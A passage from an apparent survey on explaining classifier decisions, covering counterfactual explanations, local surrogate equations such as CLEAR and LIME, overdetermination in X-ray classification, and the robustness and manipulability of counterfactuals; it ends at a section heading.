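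With complete regions, the gradual method changed the class of 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images within fairly strict limits on how different the new image could look. Within these limits, complete regions worked better than sufficient ones, and both did better than a GAN and a diffusion model. Copying the whole diseased region into the healthy image also changed the class often, but it could replace an entire skin lesion, so the gradual method shows much more precisely how little has to change. The result need not look like a real tumour, because the aim is to find what the classifier classifies as one.

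## Fitting a local equation to the classifier

A counterfactual explanation and a sufficient region both describe how the classifier treats particular inputs. A local equation estimates the classifier's score for every input near the one we want to explain. White and d'Avila Garcez argue that counterfactuals are incomplete without one, but Wachter and colleagues think these equations can mislead non-experts.

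### The dispute over equations

*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* points out that the statement that Mr Jones would have got his loan on a salary of $35,000 could be true of very different classifiers. For example, one might ignore his salary until it reaches exactly $35,000, while another might accept $34,000 if he also enrolled on an MBA. The paper compares a list of counterfactuals to physics done without looking for the governing equations. It also objects that Wachter and colleagues took their definition from a theory of knowledge without arguing that it suits explanations of classifiers.

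Wachter and colleagues' article came first, so it addresses local equations in general. Choosing a local equation means balancing accuracy, simplicity and the size of the region it covers, and the right balance depends on the user's purpose. They compare this to giving directions to a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing north is enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back, and for a very long one the driver should look for the motorway.

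A curve of a score against a single feature illustrates the problem. Straight lines fitted around the same point slope up or down depending on how wide a range they cover. Suppose someone wants a score of −10 or lower. The line that fits the curve best at her current value implies that she should move to −2.5, where the real score is 91.5. Two other lines are flat, which implies that no change would help. A fourth gives a value near 0.9, where the curve has a local peak. The counterfactual correctly gives 2.15.

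Both sides acknowledge limits to their own approach. Wachter and colleagues call the two approaches "generally incomparable", because a counterfactual does not help someone who wants to know the local slope. They also accept that counterfactuals may not be enough where understanding how a system works is important. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* accepts that an accurate equation may be too complex for non-technical users, and suggests that a bank customer might need only a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactuals. The two sides therefore disagree more about what counts as a full explanation than about what to tell the customer.

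### CLEAR for tables

White and d'Avila Garcez designed CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations viA Regression) to provide an equation and measure its accuracy. It works as follows:

1. *Search for the boundary.* Starting from the original input, CLEAR changes one feature in regular steps and keeps the others fixed until the class changes or the feature reaches the end of its permitted range. It does this for every feature.
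2. *Generate data.* It creates 50,000 artificial inputs and runs the classifier on each.
3. *Choose a balanced neighbourhood.* It divides the artificial inputs into three bands by the classifier's probability and keeps the nearest ones from each band, about 200 in all. The neighbourhood then extends from the original input to just beyond the decision boundary.
4. *Fit an equation.* The equation has to give the classifier's actual output for the original input. It may include squares of features and products of two features.
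5. *Compare.* CLEAR uses the equation to estimate how far each feature must change to reach the boundary, and compares this with the true change from step 1.

The fidelity error is the gap between the two:

fidelity error = |estimated change − true change|

For example, a neural network gave one woman a 0.69 probability of having diabetes. CLEAR approximated the network's output by 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), where

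*w* = −0.8 + 1.73 × glucose − 0.31 × glucose² + 0.25 × blood pressure

(The paper prints a plus sign before 0.31 in this equation but a minus sign in the next step. Only the minus sign gives 0.69.) The probability is 0.5 when *w* = 0. With her blood pressure fixed, that happens at a glucose value of 0.025 on the network's scale. Her actual value was 0.537, so the estimated change is −0.512. The search had found a true change of −0.557, so the fidelity error is 0.045.

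Features such as marital status have no distance to measure, so CLEAR can compare probabilities instead. In an example from *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, a network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised the probability to 0.57. The equation had estimated 0.61, an error of 0.04.

This check would also detect the bad lines in the example by Wachter and colleagues. Following one of them takes the person to −2.5 instead of 2.15, a fidelity error of 4.65. From this error, a user would know not to rely on that line, but not which line to use instead.

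### The comparison with LIME

LIME also fits an equation to artificial inputs, but it gives less weight to inputs farther from the original. If the original is far from the boundary, the inputs with the most weight may all be on one side of it. White and d'Avila Garcez used LIME's procedure to generate data and fit equations, then calculated where those equations put the boundary. They tested 100 cases from each of five datasets and repeated the tests 20 times. The table shows how often the fidelity error was below 0.25.

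| Method | Adult | Iris | Diabetes | Credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| CLEAR | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
| CLEAR, with boundary points added | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |

For the last row, CLEAR added the true boundary points from step 1 to the regression and gave each ten times the normal weight. It then tested the equation on the same points, which accounts for some of the improvement. The middle row is a better test, with an average of 62% compared with 20% for LIME.

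One could object that LIME's designers did not intend it to find boundaries. White and d'Avila Garcez reply that the test is appropriate if a satisfactory explanation must be counterfactual, as Woodward and Miller hold. This reply is convincing for someone who wants to use LIME's coefficients to work out what would change a decision, but less so for someone who only wants to know how the score responds to tiny changes.

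The usual measures of fit would not have revealed most of these errors. On the credit data, LIME's equations explained about 70% of the variation in the network's output and assigned over 94% of the test cases to the right class, but only 12% of their boundary estimates passed. Their probabilities were off by 0.08 on average, which can shift the estimated boundary a lot if the classifier's output changes slowly. If one unit of a feature changes the probability by 0.05, an error of 0.08 moves the estimated boundary by 1.6 units. CLEAR can have the same problem. In one experiment on the Adult data, its equations were not required to match the original input. They explained 97% of the variation, but only 59% of their boundary estimates passed.

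The results also support Wachter and colleagues' point about simplicity. When White and d'Avila Garcez allowed only eight terms in CLEAR's equations, between 27% and 50% of the estimates passed, depending on the dataset. With 14 terms, 39% to 80% passed, and adding more terms brought little improvement. Few loan applicants would want to read an equation with 14 terms. CLEAR can shorten it by filling in the person's values for all but one or two features, but the shorter equation holds only while those values stay the same.

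The search in step 1 changes only one feature at a time, so it can miss the causes of an overdetermined decision. If two features are each enough for a refusal, changing only one doesn't reverse it, so CLEAR finds no boundary point for either feature and has nothing to compare the equation with. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest adding counterfactuals that change several features at once, and their later method for images does this.

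### Why additive scores fail when either cause is enough

An additive equation gives each feature a fixed score and adds up the scores of the features that are present. It cannot represent a rule like "A or B". The table shows the additive equations that are the least-squares fits to "A or B" and "A and B", with all four combinations weighted equally.

| A | B | "A or B" | Closest additive equation | "A and B" | Closest additive equation |
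|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

For "A or B", the equation is 0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B. A's score of 0.5 is the average output with A (1) minus the average output without it (0.5). Every prediction is off by 0.25, and one is 1.25, which is impossible for a probability. For "A and B", the equation is −0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B. Both equations give A and B a score of 0.5, so a chart of the scores would look identical for the two rules.

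*Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same problem as its main argument against using LIME and SHAP for overdetermined decisions. If A and B each raise the probability above 0.99, two scores of more than 0.99 would add up to more than 1.98, but the total cannot exceed 1. Adding a constant doesn't help. Since A alone gives at least 0.99, B can add at most 0.01, and the same goes for A. The constant would then have to be at least 0.98, so the equation would predict the class even when both causes were absent.

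Shapley values, which SHAP uses, do not distinguish the rules either. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output over all the orders in which we could add the features. Under "A or B", A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Under "A and B", it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. The average is 1/2 under both rules, as it is for B. These values divide the output fairly, but they don't show someone who wants to reverse the decision whether to remove one cause or both.

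One solution is to add a term for the combination, as in A + B − A×B, which reproduces "A or B" exactly. Another is to convert the sum into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), which flattens out near 0 and 1. If *w* = −5 + 10A + 10B, the probability is 0.007 with neither cause, 0.993 with either and almost exactly 1 with both. If *w* = −15 + 10A + 10B, the probability reaches 0.993 only with both causes. The coefficients are again the same for "or" and "and", and only the constant differs, so the reader needs the whole equation to tell them apart.

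A logistic equation without combination terms cannot represent every kind of overdetermination. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has both A and B or both C and D, and no one else. The coefficients in each of these pairs must add up to at least the amount needed to reach the threshold, so all four must total at least twice that amount. But A and C together must fall short, and so must B and D, which would require the same four coefficients to total less than twice that amount, so no set of coefficients fits the lender's rule.

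### CLEAR Image

CLEAR Image, the method by White and colleagues, extends CLEAR to images and uses a logistic equation. Their main application is chest X-rays that a neural network labels as showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The program explains why the network returned this label and not "healthy":

1. *Create a contrast image.* A GAN generates a healthy version of the X-ray. The program blends the generated lungs into the original and leaves everything outside the lungs unchanged.
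2. *Divide the image into segments.* Areas where the two images differ strongly become segments. The program then divides up other areas by their texture and brightness, because the network may also rely on areas that the GAN hardly changed.
3. *Replace segments.* The program replaces every combination of one to four segments with the same parts of the contrast image and runs the network each time. With 12 segments, there are 793 combinations.
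4. *Fit a logistic equation.* Each segment has a value of 1 if it comes from the original and 0 if it comes from the contrast image. The combinations that switch the class, and of which no segment could have stayed unchanged, get extra weight.
5. *Measure the error.* For these combinations, the program compares the equation's probability with the network's.

In one X-ray, replacing segment 4 or segment 11 alone did not change the network's output. Replacing both lowered the probability of effusion to 0.43, so the label became "healthy". The equation gave 0.44, a fidelity error of 0.01. This test is less demanding than the one for tables, because the equation had to fit these same combinations closely. In the X-ray settings listed in the 2021 preprint by White, Ngan and colleagues, each combination had a weight of 200. The settings also allowed at most six segments in the equation and no combination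 terms.

Another X-ray shows how the program identifies overdetermination. The equation's constant is −4.9, which is also the value of *w* for the contrast image, since all its segments have a value of 0. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.01. Putting the original segment 9 back adds 11.7:

−4.9 + 11.7 = 6.8

A probability of 0.99 requires *w* to be about 4.6, since ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. According to the equation, segment 9 is therefore sufficient by itself, with a probability of 0.999, and segment 11 is also sufficient by itself. The program had to replace segments 4, 9, 11 and 12 together to make the network label this X-ray healthy. With these segments replaced, the equation gave a probability of 0.08 and the network gave 0.09.

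White and colleagues also tested the method on artificial images, which count as diseased if they contain a square and either a triangle or a small ellipse with a thin outline. This rule has the same structure as the lending rule "refuse if D and (I or E)". In the example they report, the fitted equation recovered the rule, since the probability exceeds 0.99 only when the segment containing the square is present together with at least one of the segments containing the other two shapes.

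### How far the sufficiency claim holds

White and colleagues write that segment 9 or 11 guarantees a probability above 0.99 whatever happens to the other segments. But they also say their method can detect segments with negative coefficients, which would lower the probability. A probability of 0.99 requires *w* = 4.6, and segment 9 alone gives *w* = 6.8, a margin of 2.2. If another original segment had a coefficient of −3, restoring both would give *w* = 3.8 and a probability of 0.978. The guarantee for segment 9 therefore holds only if the negative coefficients add up to no more than 2.2 in size. They would have to add up to more than 6.8 for the image to lose its label.

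The equation may also be less accurate for an X-ray in which only segment 9 is original, because nearly all of its segments have been replaced. According to the published article, the program fits the equation to images with up to four replaced segments, so applying it to this X-ray means extrapolating. The preprint describes a version that also used random replacements, which would reduce this problem. With either version, we can check the claim for the contrast image by putting segment 9 into it and running the network once.

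Even if the network confirms the result, it holds only for one contrast image. The program could draw different segments with a different healthy version, and segment 9 might not be sufficient when surrounded by different lungs. White and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a key limitation. The two images must also line up, and a GAN can be hard to train. White and colleagues suggest using real images where scans share a standard alignment, as brain scans often do, or black or blurred patches if no contrast image is available. They expect fidelity with such patches to be similar to LIME's, but the program would still report the error.

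### Results on 95 X-rays

White and colleagues tested the method on 95 X-rays with effusion. The table shows the smallest number of segments the program had to replace to switch the label to "healthy".

| Segments replaced | Share of X-rays |
|---|---|
| One | 17% |
| Two | 30% |
| Three | 24% |
| Four | 24% |
| No set of up to four worked | 5% |

White and colleagues also report that 17% of the X-rays were overdetermined. None of these are in the table's first row, because a segment that can switch the label on its own belongs to every sufficient set.

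Their figure for overdetermination is low because by default they count only single segments that raise the probability above 0.99. Under the broader definition used earlier, which counts any two sufficient sets, at least 78% of the X-rays were overdetermined, because switching the label took more than one segment. The two figures are compatible because many of the sufficient sets may overlap or consist of several segments.

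All these shares depend on how the program draws the segments. If replacing a single segment never switches the label, the program enlarges some segments and tries again, within limits. Replacing a larger segment is more likely to switch the label, so the 17% in the first row is partly a result of the method and would probably change with different settings.

White and colleagues also compared CLEAR Image with LIME and two other attribution methods. A hospital doctor had marked the signs of effusion on each X-ray, and the score measured how well each method's most important areas matched the marks. CLEAR Image scored 27% higher on average, and 31% higher on the artificial images. However, the score measures agreement with the doctor, and a network can reach the right label using features a doctor would ignore. CLEAR Image also has an advantage in this test because it changes only the lungs,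 so it cannot highlight anything outside them. It would miss a mark at the edge of the X-ray even if the network partly relied on it.

White and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first explanation method that can identify overdetermination. The year before their preprint, however, structured attention graphs had shown several sufficient regions in one photograph, and Ignatiev and colleagues had listed every sufficient set for classifiers of tabular data. CLEAR Image adds an equation that shows how the regions combine, and a specific contrast class. White and colleagues did not test whether people understand its reports. They say a user study should come next, but that fidelity should be measured first.

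### Later work on fidelity

A local equation can be inaccurate because the program fits it to unsuitable points or because the equation has the wrong form. To address both problems, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, draw points directly from a ball around the input and fit an equation whose slopes can change at certain values. For example, if income is in thousands of pounds, the term max(0, income − 30) has no effect up to £30,000 and then rises steadily.

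They compared it with LIME and with LEMON, which uses the same kind of sampling but a linear equation. On five datasets, LEMON's average error was 47% lower than LIME's, and the new method's was 32% lower than LEMON's, so LIME's sampling and its linear equation both contribute to its error. For a random forest trained on wine data, with LIME's default neighbourhood size, the typical errors in the predicted probability were 0.376 for LIME, 0.124 for LEMON and 0.065 for the new method. Shrestha and colleagues point out that this default is too large to be truly local.

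*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the boundary, as CLEAR does. It creates 150 slightly altered copies of the input, then uses one adversarial attack to push each copy across the boundary and a second to push it back. This gives 150 pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic equation to them. Unlike CLEAR's boundary points, which each differ from the original input in one feature, these points can differ from it in every feature.

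Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 neural networks and measured fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an equation no better than a constant. The best version averaged 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. On two networks, however, an existing method did better than every version of ABLE. The comparison is uneven because they evaluated each existing method on points from its own neighbourhood. Neither *ABLE* nor *Beyond Linear Surrogates* includes CLEAR in its comparison, and neither measures how accurately an equation predicts the change needed to reach the boundary.

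An average over a neighbourhood can also hide large errors near the input. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted a logistic equation around each of 50 points close to a neural network's decision boundary. The mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a short distance of the fitted point. Only 4% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the average. CLEAR for tables avoids an error at the input by forcing the equation to match the classifier there.

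Burger also added random noise to five features of the Adult data. About 73% of the resulting records described impossible people, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Sampling that preserved the correlations between features did no better. He then fitted LIME's type of equation to a random forest, using real people similar to the person whose prediction he was explaining. Shuffling their feature values, which breaks the links between features, changed the most important feature in 16% to 20% of cases, but the average squared error stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Equations that fit almost equally well can therefore rank the features differently, so a low error doesn't show that only one set of coefficients fits.

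## Different explanations for the same decision

Two people who ask why the same applicant was refused can get different counterfactual explanations, even if they agree on how to measure distance and the refusal has only one sufficient set. The explanation can change with the choice between equally accurate models, the search program, tiny differences in the input, and the interests of whoever supplies the model or picks the explanation.

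### Equally accurate models

Imagine a lender that looks only at income and has records of 100 past borrowers. One rule approves everyone who earns at least £45,000, and another approves everyone who earns at least £46,000. Two of the borrowers earned between these amounts. One repaid and the other did not, so each rule is right about one of them. The rules agree about everyone else, so they are equally accurate and the records give the lender no reason to prefer either. But an applicant refused under the first rule would be told that £45,000 would have been enough, and the second rule would still refuse her at that income.

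*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) uses the term "cost of negative surprise" for the extra change that a competing model requires, which is £1,000 here.

The smallest change that would reverse a decision is also the most likely to stop working when the model is updated. Suppose the lender retrains its model before the applicant, who earns £30,000, can act on the advice. The new threshold is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of £45,000 and a standard deviation of £2,000.

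| Income in the counterfactual | Raise needed | Chance that the new model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| £45,000 | £15,000 | 50% |
| £46,000 | £16,000 | 69% |
| £47,000 | £17,000 | 84% |
| £49,000 | £19,000 | 98% |

If the new model accepts an income of £45,000, it also accepts every higher income. Every other valid counterfactual on this line is therefore at least as likely to work under the new model as the nearest one. A safety margin of £4,000 makes the advice almost certain to work, but the applicant then needs a 27% larger raise.

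Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on two credit datasets. They collected linear models and random forests with similar error rates, generated counterfactuals for one model and checked whether they also worked on the others. Two of their search methods minimised the change. A third used an autoencoder to keep counterfactuals close to realistic cases. Its counterfactuals worked on other models more often in almost every comparison, but they required larger changes. In one dataset, correctly accepted people had mostly paid their bills on time. The method by Ustun and colleagues often left an applicant's late payments unchanged to stay close to the original, while the autoencoder's counterfactuals usually had few or no late payments.

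The problem also occurs with images and text. Gemou and colleagues found gaps between similarly accurate image models, and two language encoders for film reviews differed by 19 percentage points in search success.

### Counterfactuals after retraining

*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. In earlier studies, researchers tested their own methods against model changes they had chosen themselves, so scores were not comparable across studies. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. They generated counterfactuals from each original network and checked them on all its altered versions.

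One kind of change was to retrain the network on the same data from a different random starting point. On average, the retrained networks classified only 4.6% of test cases differently. But on the breast cancer data, they did not assign the target class to half of the counterfactuals found with Wachter and colleagues' search method. This happens because the networks' classifications differ mostly near the decision boundary, where a search for the smallest change places counterfactuals.

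The next table gives the results for HELOC, a dataset about home equity loans, averaged over all eight kinds of change. Distance is the average change per feature, measured in median absolute deviations.

| Method | Precaution against model changes | Survived | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | none | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest neighbour | none | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| APΔS | tests small random changes to the network's weights | 94.7% | 0.363 |
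| BetaRCE | tests the counterfactual on retrained models | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | rules out failure under any small change to the weights | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced | requires nearby points to get the new class too | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | the same, with a higher threshold | 100.0% | 1.367 |

RobX makes 1,000 slightly altered copies of a candidate and runs the classifier on each. It subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their average, and if the result is too low, it moves the candidate towards a real case that passes the test. BetaRCE trains 32 models on random resamples of the data. It accepts a candidate only if the results show, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of such models would give the new class. If the true share were exactly 90%, all 32 models would give the new class only 3.4% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.034). This is below the 5% that 95% confidence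 allows, so a candidate is accepted if all 32 models give the new class.

These methods make counterfactuals more stable but place them further from the original data. The balanced version of RobX produced counterfactuals 2.2 times as far away as those from the Wachter search on HELOC and three times as far on diabetes data. The strict version placed them further still, with almost no additional stability.

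However, counterfactuals farther from the original input are not always more stable. On HELOC, the nearest-neighbour method's counterfactuals were almost as far away as BetaRCE's but survived much less often. APΔS found counterfactuals that were both nearer and more stable than those of the Wachter search. The Wachter search does not always find the nearest counterfactual and can take a long route to a point just past the boundary. Stability depends on how far the counterfactual lies beyond the boundary, in places where other models are likely to agree.

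APΔS was much less reliable on the breast cancer data, where 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid after small random changes to the weights, but only 11% did after the network was retrained from a new random start. Its formal guarantee covers only the first kind of change. Kostrzewa and Zięba also tried to extend the guarantee to independently retrained networks by allowing for much larger changes to the weights. APΔS then found no counterfactual in any of their trials, because two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026), which places counterfactuals deep inside the new class to create a "safety buffer", likewise gives a guarantee only for a stated size of change. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a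 different kind of guarantee for random forests, which covers the randomness of retraining.

The survival rates also leave out counterfactuals that were invalid from the start. On a wine dataset, 27% of the counterfactuals from a method called ROAR-LIME were invalid for the original network. Of the valid ones, 93% survived, so only 68% of requests led to a counterfactual that worked both before and after the change.

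### Asking several models to agree

Kostrzewa, Zięba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, let the user choose the safety margin. They train a set of models on different samples of the data and record the average probability these models give to each case. A generator learns what cases look like at each level of this average. To explain a decision, the program searches for a nearby realistic case whose average is at least *γ*. A higher *γ* pushes the counterfactual further from the boundary, and the user can change *γ* without retraining the generator.

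Kostrzewa and colleagues describe *γ* as the share of models that must agree, but an average probability doesn't measure that share. If ten models each give a case a probability of 0.6, all ten accept it, although the average is only 0.6. The generator only estimates where the models agree, so the user still has to run the classifier on the result.

An ensemble can represent only the changes its designer thought of. If the lender later adds a feature or tightens its criteria after a recession, agreement among the current models is little evidence of how the new model will decide. Kostrzewa and colleagues mention another option, in which the lender adds the counterfactuals it has already issued to the training data for its next model. This shifts the burden from the applicant to the lender, but only the lender can do it. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in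 Computational Argumentation* (2025) notes that it isn't obvious how to determine a counterfactual at all when several models perform equally well.

Whether to include a margin depends on what the explanation is for. Someone planning to reapply next year is better off aiming for £49,000. For someone who wants to know why the present model refused her, that figure overstates her shortfall by £4,000.

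### Different search programs

Different programs can return different counterfactuals even for the same model. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) applies ten counterfactual methods, SHAP and a rule-based method called Anchors to the decisions of a random forest and a neural network on 40 datasets. With 200 cases per dataset, the study produced 192,000 explanations.

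In one case, the classifier predicted that a 26-year-old woman would earn no more than $50,000. One of the ten methods found no counterfactual, and two changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. DiCE raised her capital gains to $28,533 and her age to 50. Most of the others changed her race or sex, and one changed her record to describe a man who had never married but whose family role was "wife".

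Brughmans and colleagues measured how much freedom this gives someone who can choose among the ten methods. In the average case, 99.6% of the features were missing from at least one counterfactual, so that person could leave out almost any feature. Including a particular feature was harder but often possible, since between 62% and 63% of the features appeared in at least one counterfactual.

The first figure is less surprising than it looks because a counterfactual that changes two of 14 features already leaves out 86% of them, and some of those may not have influenced the decision. The second figure depends heavily on which methods are compared. The four designed only to make small changes covered 36% to 37% of the features between them, while the six also designed for plausibility covered 58% to 59%, largely because they changed more features each time.

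The methods disagree partly because they have different aims and distance measures, but methods with similar aims can also disagree. DiCE and one version of NICE are both designed mainly to stay close to the original. Yet on average, more than half of the features that each one changed were ones the other did not change. NICE starts from a real case in the other class, whereas this version of DiCE tries random changes. By contrast, two versions of NICE with the same search procedure and similar goals gave very similar explanations. The type of classifier made almost no difference.

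Valid counterfactuals can differ without any of them being wrong. An exact search such as MACE would remove the differences that come from stopping too early, although several inputs may still be equally near. Another remedy is to show several counterfactuals, but every alternative is at least as far away as the nearest one, and a long list is harder to understand. Brughmans and colleagues consider combining many counterfactuals into one summary, but point out that different programs might produce different summaries.

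### Nearly identical inputs

Similar people would presumably expect similar advice. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022), Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove that no method can always both give similar people similar advice and show them how to get a better outcome. One of the paper's examples comes from van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card.

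In the example, a program accepts a portrait only if the person is brighter or darker than the background by at least some amount, say 20. Let *x* be the brightness of the person minus that of the background, so the program rejects every photograph with *x* between −20 and 20. Two photographs with *x* = 1 and *x* = −1 look almost the same, but the nearest counterfactual is at *x* = 20 for the first and *x* = −20 for the second. The advice is therefore to make the person brighter relative to the background in the first photograph and darker in the second.

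The theorem concerns explanations that give a direction for changing the input. A counterfactual explanation does this because it leads from the original input to the changed one. Fokkema and colleagues consider two properties:

- *Recourse sensitivity.* Whenever a person can reach a good enough outcome by moving at most a distance *δ*, the explanation points towards such an outcome. Its length does not matter, but it cannot be zero.
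- *Robustness.* The explanation changes continuously with the input, so it never jumps.

Under three mild assumptions, there is always a continuous model for which no explanation method has both properties. First, whether an outcome is good enough depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. Second, at least one output is not good enough for a person to keep, but moving from it to some other output would be a sufficient improvement. Third, people can move along some straight line longer than *δ*.

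The railway photograph shows why. Suppose people can change *x* by at most 25.

1. If *x* is between 5 and 20, only 20 is within reach, so the explanation must be positive.
2. If *x* is between −20 and −5, only −20 is within reach, so the explanation must be negative.
3. If *x* is between −5 and 5, both are within reach, and the explanation may point either way.
4. An explanation that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives no direction, although two changes would work.

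The proof for the general case constructs a similar function along the line. Nearest counterfactuals always point to an outcome within reach if there is one, so they cannot always change continuously. Some attribution methods have the opposite problem. For example, SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over slightly altered inputs, always changes continuously, but it returns zero for every pixel of a photograph in which the person and the background are equally bright, and so does not point to any change.

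Some models do not have this problem. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, every rejected input has exactly one nearest counterfactual under straight-line distance. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the explanation then changes continuously with the input. The invented lender's linear rule meets this condition, but the photograph program does not because it accepts −20 and 20 and rejects the values between them.

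It is unclear how many people this affects. Inputs with two equally near counterfactuals are rare, but anyone close to such an input could get very different advice if their details changed slightly. Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem to occur in most models more complex than a linear one, but they did not measure how often it occurs among real applicants.

Xu and Wu (2024), in *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms*, argue that it is unfair to blame the explanation method for jumps caused by the shape of the boundary. They propose comparing how far each input has to move instead of where it ends up. For the photographs with *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, both distances are 19, although the counterfactuals are 40 apart. An exact search always passes this test for two inputs with the same class, because the first could move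 to the second and then follow its route. Their distances to the boundary therefore cannot differ by more than the distance between them. A larger difference shows that the search has missed a nearer counterfactual. But the test would not help two people who need to know why they received opposite advice.

Always giving the same direction would make the advice consistent, but it can require much larger changes. If everyone were advised to make the person brighter, someone with *x* = −19 would have to increase *x* by 39 instead of decreasing it by 1. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving a set of options instead. The people with *x* = 1 and *x* = −1 would both learn that 20 and −20 are acceptable, though one of the options would be slightly further away, at 21 instead of 19. They also suggest describing the change with a more abstract feature. "Increase the contrast" is the right advice for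 both photographs, as long as their owners can work out how to do it.

### Who supplies the model and picks the explanation

An auditor might compare how much two groups would have to change to get a better decision. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest supplier can build a model that passes this check even though one group has much easier options. They tested four search methods, including DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' method, on data about German credit applicants and violent crime in American communities.

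On the crime data, the Wachter search found counterfactuals at an average distance of 35.7 for communities with a black majority and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. After a tiny change to the inputs of the second group, that group's average distance fell to 1.8. Across all methods and both datasets, such changes cut the distance to the counterfactuals by a factor of 1.8 to 20. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year was enough. The manipulated models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

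The manipulation works because these methods start at the original input and reduce an objective step by step, so they can stop at a local minimum. Slack and colleagues measured both distances from the unaltered input, which means the search from that input had missed nearer counterfactuals. An exact search such as MACE would have found them, but the networks on which Karimi and colleagues tested MACE were far smaller than the manipulated ones, which had four layers of 200 units.

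Starting the search from a randomly altered copy of the input was the most effective defence. On the crime data, it reduced the supplier's advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2. It also found nearer counterfactuals for both groups. Slack and colleagues also recommend letting the search change fewer features, which can move the nearest counterfactual further away but never closer. Their third defence is to use smaller models, but when they reduced the network to a quarter of its size, its accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

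A lender can mislead applicants without manipulating its model. If the classifier relies on race, the lender can run several explanation programs and show an applicant a valid counterfactual that mentions only her capital gains. She can check that the change would work, but not what the other programs found. The lender can also try different settings, or rerun a randomized program until it produces an answer the lender likes.

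Brughmans and colleagues therefore think the most practical remedy at present is to make lenders document how they chose the explanation and submit their reasons to an independent auditor. The applicant would still get only one or a few counterfactuals, and these would not have to be any further from her own data. However, she would have to rely on the auditor to notice what the lender had left out.

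## What one explanation shows about the model

Even a stable and honestly chosen counterfactual supports only a few conclusions about the model. Suppose a lender's classifier accepts anyone who earns at least £45,000 and ignores everything else. For an applicant who earns £30,000, a search program returns a counterfactual with an income of £46,000 and a different postcode. This counterfactual is valid. The two inputs differ only in income and postcode, and the classifier accepts one and rejects the other, so the decision must depend on at least one of those features, but this doesn't prove that postcode matters.

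We can test whether each change was needed by undoing one at a time. With the new income and her old postcode, the lender still accepts her. With the new postcode and her old income, it refuses her, which shows that income matters. A counterfactual that changes five features needs five such runs. Proving that the whole set is minimal takes up to 30, because any smaller combination of the five might also switch the class.

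Undoing one change in a counterfactual can show that a feature matters, but it can't show that a feature is irrelevant. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a high income or no debts, and the counterfactual gives a rejected applicant both. Undoing either change leaves the applicant accepted, although both features matter.

### When race is missing from the explanation

Wachter and colleagues point out that if the nearest counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision about that person depends on race, since a needless change would only have added distance. But race may still have affected the decision even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. This asymmetry is especially important for race and other features protected by discrimination law.

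Their law-school network shows how this happens. The data coded white students as 0 and black students as 1. When the search could give race any value and measured distance on the raw numbers, it changed race for all five students. For a white student with an exam score of 18.3, it moved race from 0 to −1, further from the code for black. When race had to be 0 or 1 in a search of the same network, this student's explanation included only grades and the exam score, because the student already had the race value that led to better predictions.

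The published figures suggest that the restricted search also missed a nearer counterfactual for the white student whose prediction had to fall to average. The one it found had an impossible grade-point average of −1.6 and was at a distance of 5.7. The unrestricted search had found one at a distance of 0.93 by setting race to 0.9 and barely changing the grades. Setting race to 1 instead would almost certainly have given a counterfactual much nearer than 5.7.

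Wachter and colleagues doubt that explanations of individual decisions can establish that a model is fair, and they expect large-scale statistics to be better at uncovering systematic bias. They contrast their method with fairness research on the reverse question of whether a decision would stay the same if the person's race or sex were different. An auditor can ask this about every applicant, but a hidden backup cause can still mask the effect of either. Finding that race affected a decision does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because the law may accept a justification for using it.

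### Size, importance and the next applicant

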